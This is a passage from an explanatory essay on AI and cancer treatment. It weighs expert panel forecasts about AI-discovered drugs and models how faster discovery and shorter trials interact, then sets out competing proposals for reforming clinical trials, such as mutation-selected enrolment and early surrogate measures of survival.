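Amodei also argues that medicine, unlike many technologies, generally reaches people once someone has developed it. But many panellists doubted that new AI-discovered treatments would do much to reduce deaths from infectious diseases in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep those deaths high. Several thought AI might save more lives by reducing poverty. Cancer patients in poor countries face similar obstacles, so even after a cure exists, it could take many years to lower deaths worldwide.

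These forecasts are weak evidence about cancer in particular, because the published results include no question on cancer deaths. The panel's members can't find out within their working lives whether they were right about 2100, and in the institute's own tournament, accuracy on near-term questions was almost unrelated to people's long-term beliefs.

A year earlier, the institute had asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about AI in science and medicine. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the answers of 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and about 1,000 members of the public. The experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. By November 2026, AI had contributed to computer-checked proofs for three of the problems. Independent experts were still examining some of the work, but the forecasts already look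 far too low.

The same experts expected AI-discovered products to make up 1.6% of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. The superforecasters expected 45% in 2040. The 2027 forecast can be tested soon, and the result may depend on whether the judges count zasocitinib as an AI discovery.

The experts also expected about 30% of medical papers to mention using AI by 2030, up from 3% in 2022. So they expected AI to spread through medical research much faster than it would change what doctors prescribe. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) note in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' predictions. The mathematics results are a reason to trust the panel less on what AI can do, but they are weak evidence about its forecasts for drugs, where the first new AI-designed molecule is still waiting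 for approval.

### Changing how trials work

AI could improve without governments shortening drug testing, or the reverse, so a forecast of cures needs a separate estimate for each. The model of drug flow shows how the two interact. Each cell in the table gives the number of years' worth of new drugs, measured at today's pace, that would arrive over ten years.

| | Testing takes 8 years | Testing takes 4 years |
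|---|---|---|
| Discovery at today's rate | 10 | 14 |
| Ten times as many good candidates | 28 | 68 |

Halving the length of testing adds four years' worth of drugs if discovery stays the same, but 40 years' worth if discovery is ten times as productive. People who expect a surge in discovery therefore have reason to care about trial rules. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for regulators to fast-track high-quality drug candidates and to avoid "excessive skepticism" towards treatments that work very well. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has also urged the US government to streamline testing and approval, according to Transformer.

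The pharmacologist David Siderovski told Fortune that some bottlenecks in drug development are intentional, to make sure that drugs are safe and work. Cutting paperwork between trials would save time at little risk, but if doctors watched patients for a shorter period, they would learn less about the drug.

The scientist Ruxandra Teslo disagrees with Amodei about what to change. She argues that improving a drug's odds of success doesn't make it faster to prove that the drug works. Amodei wants early trials to require less, while Teslo wants more of them, started sooner. More early trials would also produce the human data that AI lacks, so her proposal would help even if AI-designed drugs turn out no better than ordinary ones.

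Javorsky proposes requiring less evidence for a drug's first approval but more from the trials that follow, and withdrawing the drug quickly if they don't confirm the benefit. She also wants trials to choose patients by the biology of their tumours. Suppose a drug raises survival from 60% to 90% in the 30% of patients whose tumours have a certain mutation, and does nothing for the rest. Across all patients, survival rises only to 69%, and a trial needs about 440 people in each group to detect the difference. If researchers enrol only patients with the mutation, they need about 30 in each group, and must screen around 200 people to find them. Doctors already run trials like this, but they have to know which mutation matters, and AI might help them find it.

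Amodei and Teslo both want better early measures of success. If a blood test after three months reliably predicted survival after five years, a trial could finish years sooner. But to validate such a test, researchers have to follow patients for the full five years at least once and check that treatments that improve the test result also extend life. AI could avoid some of this wait by searching the records of completed trials for promising tests. However, a test that works for existing drugs may fail for drugs that attack cancer in new ways, which are the drugs Amodei expects AI to discover.
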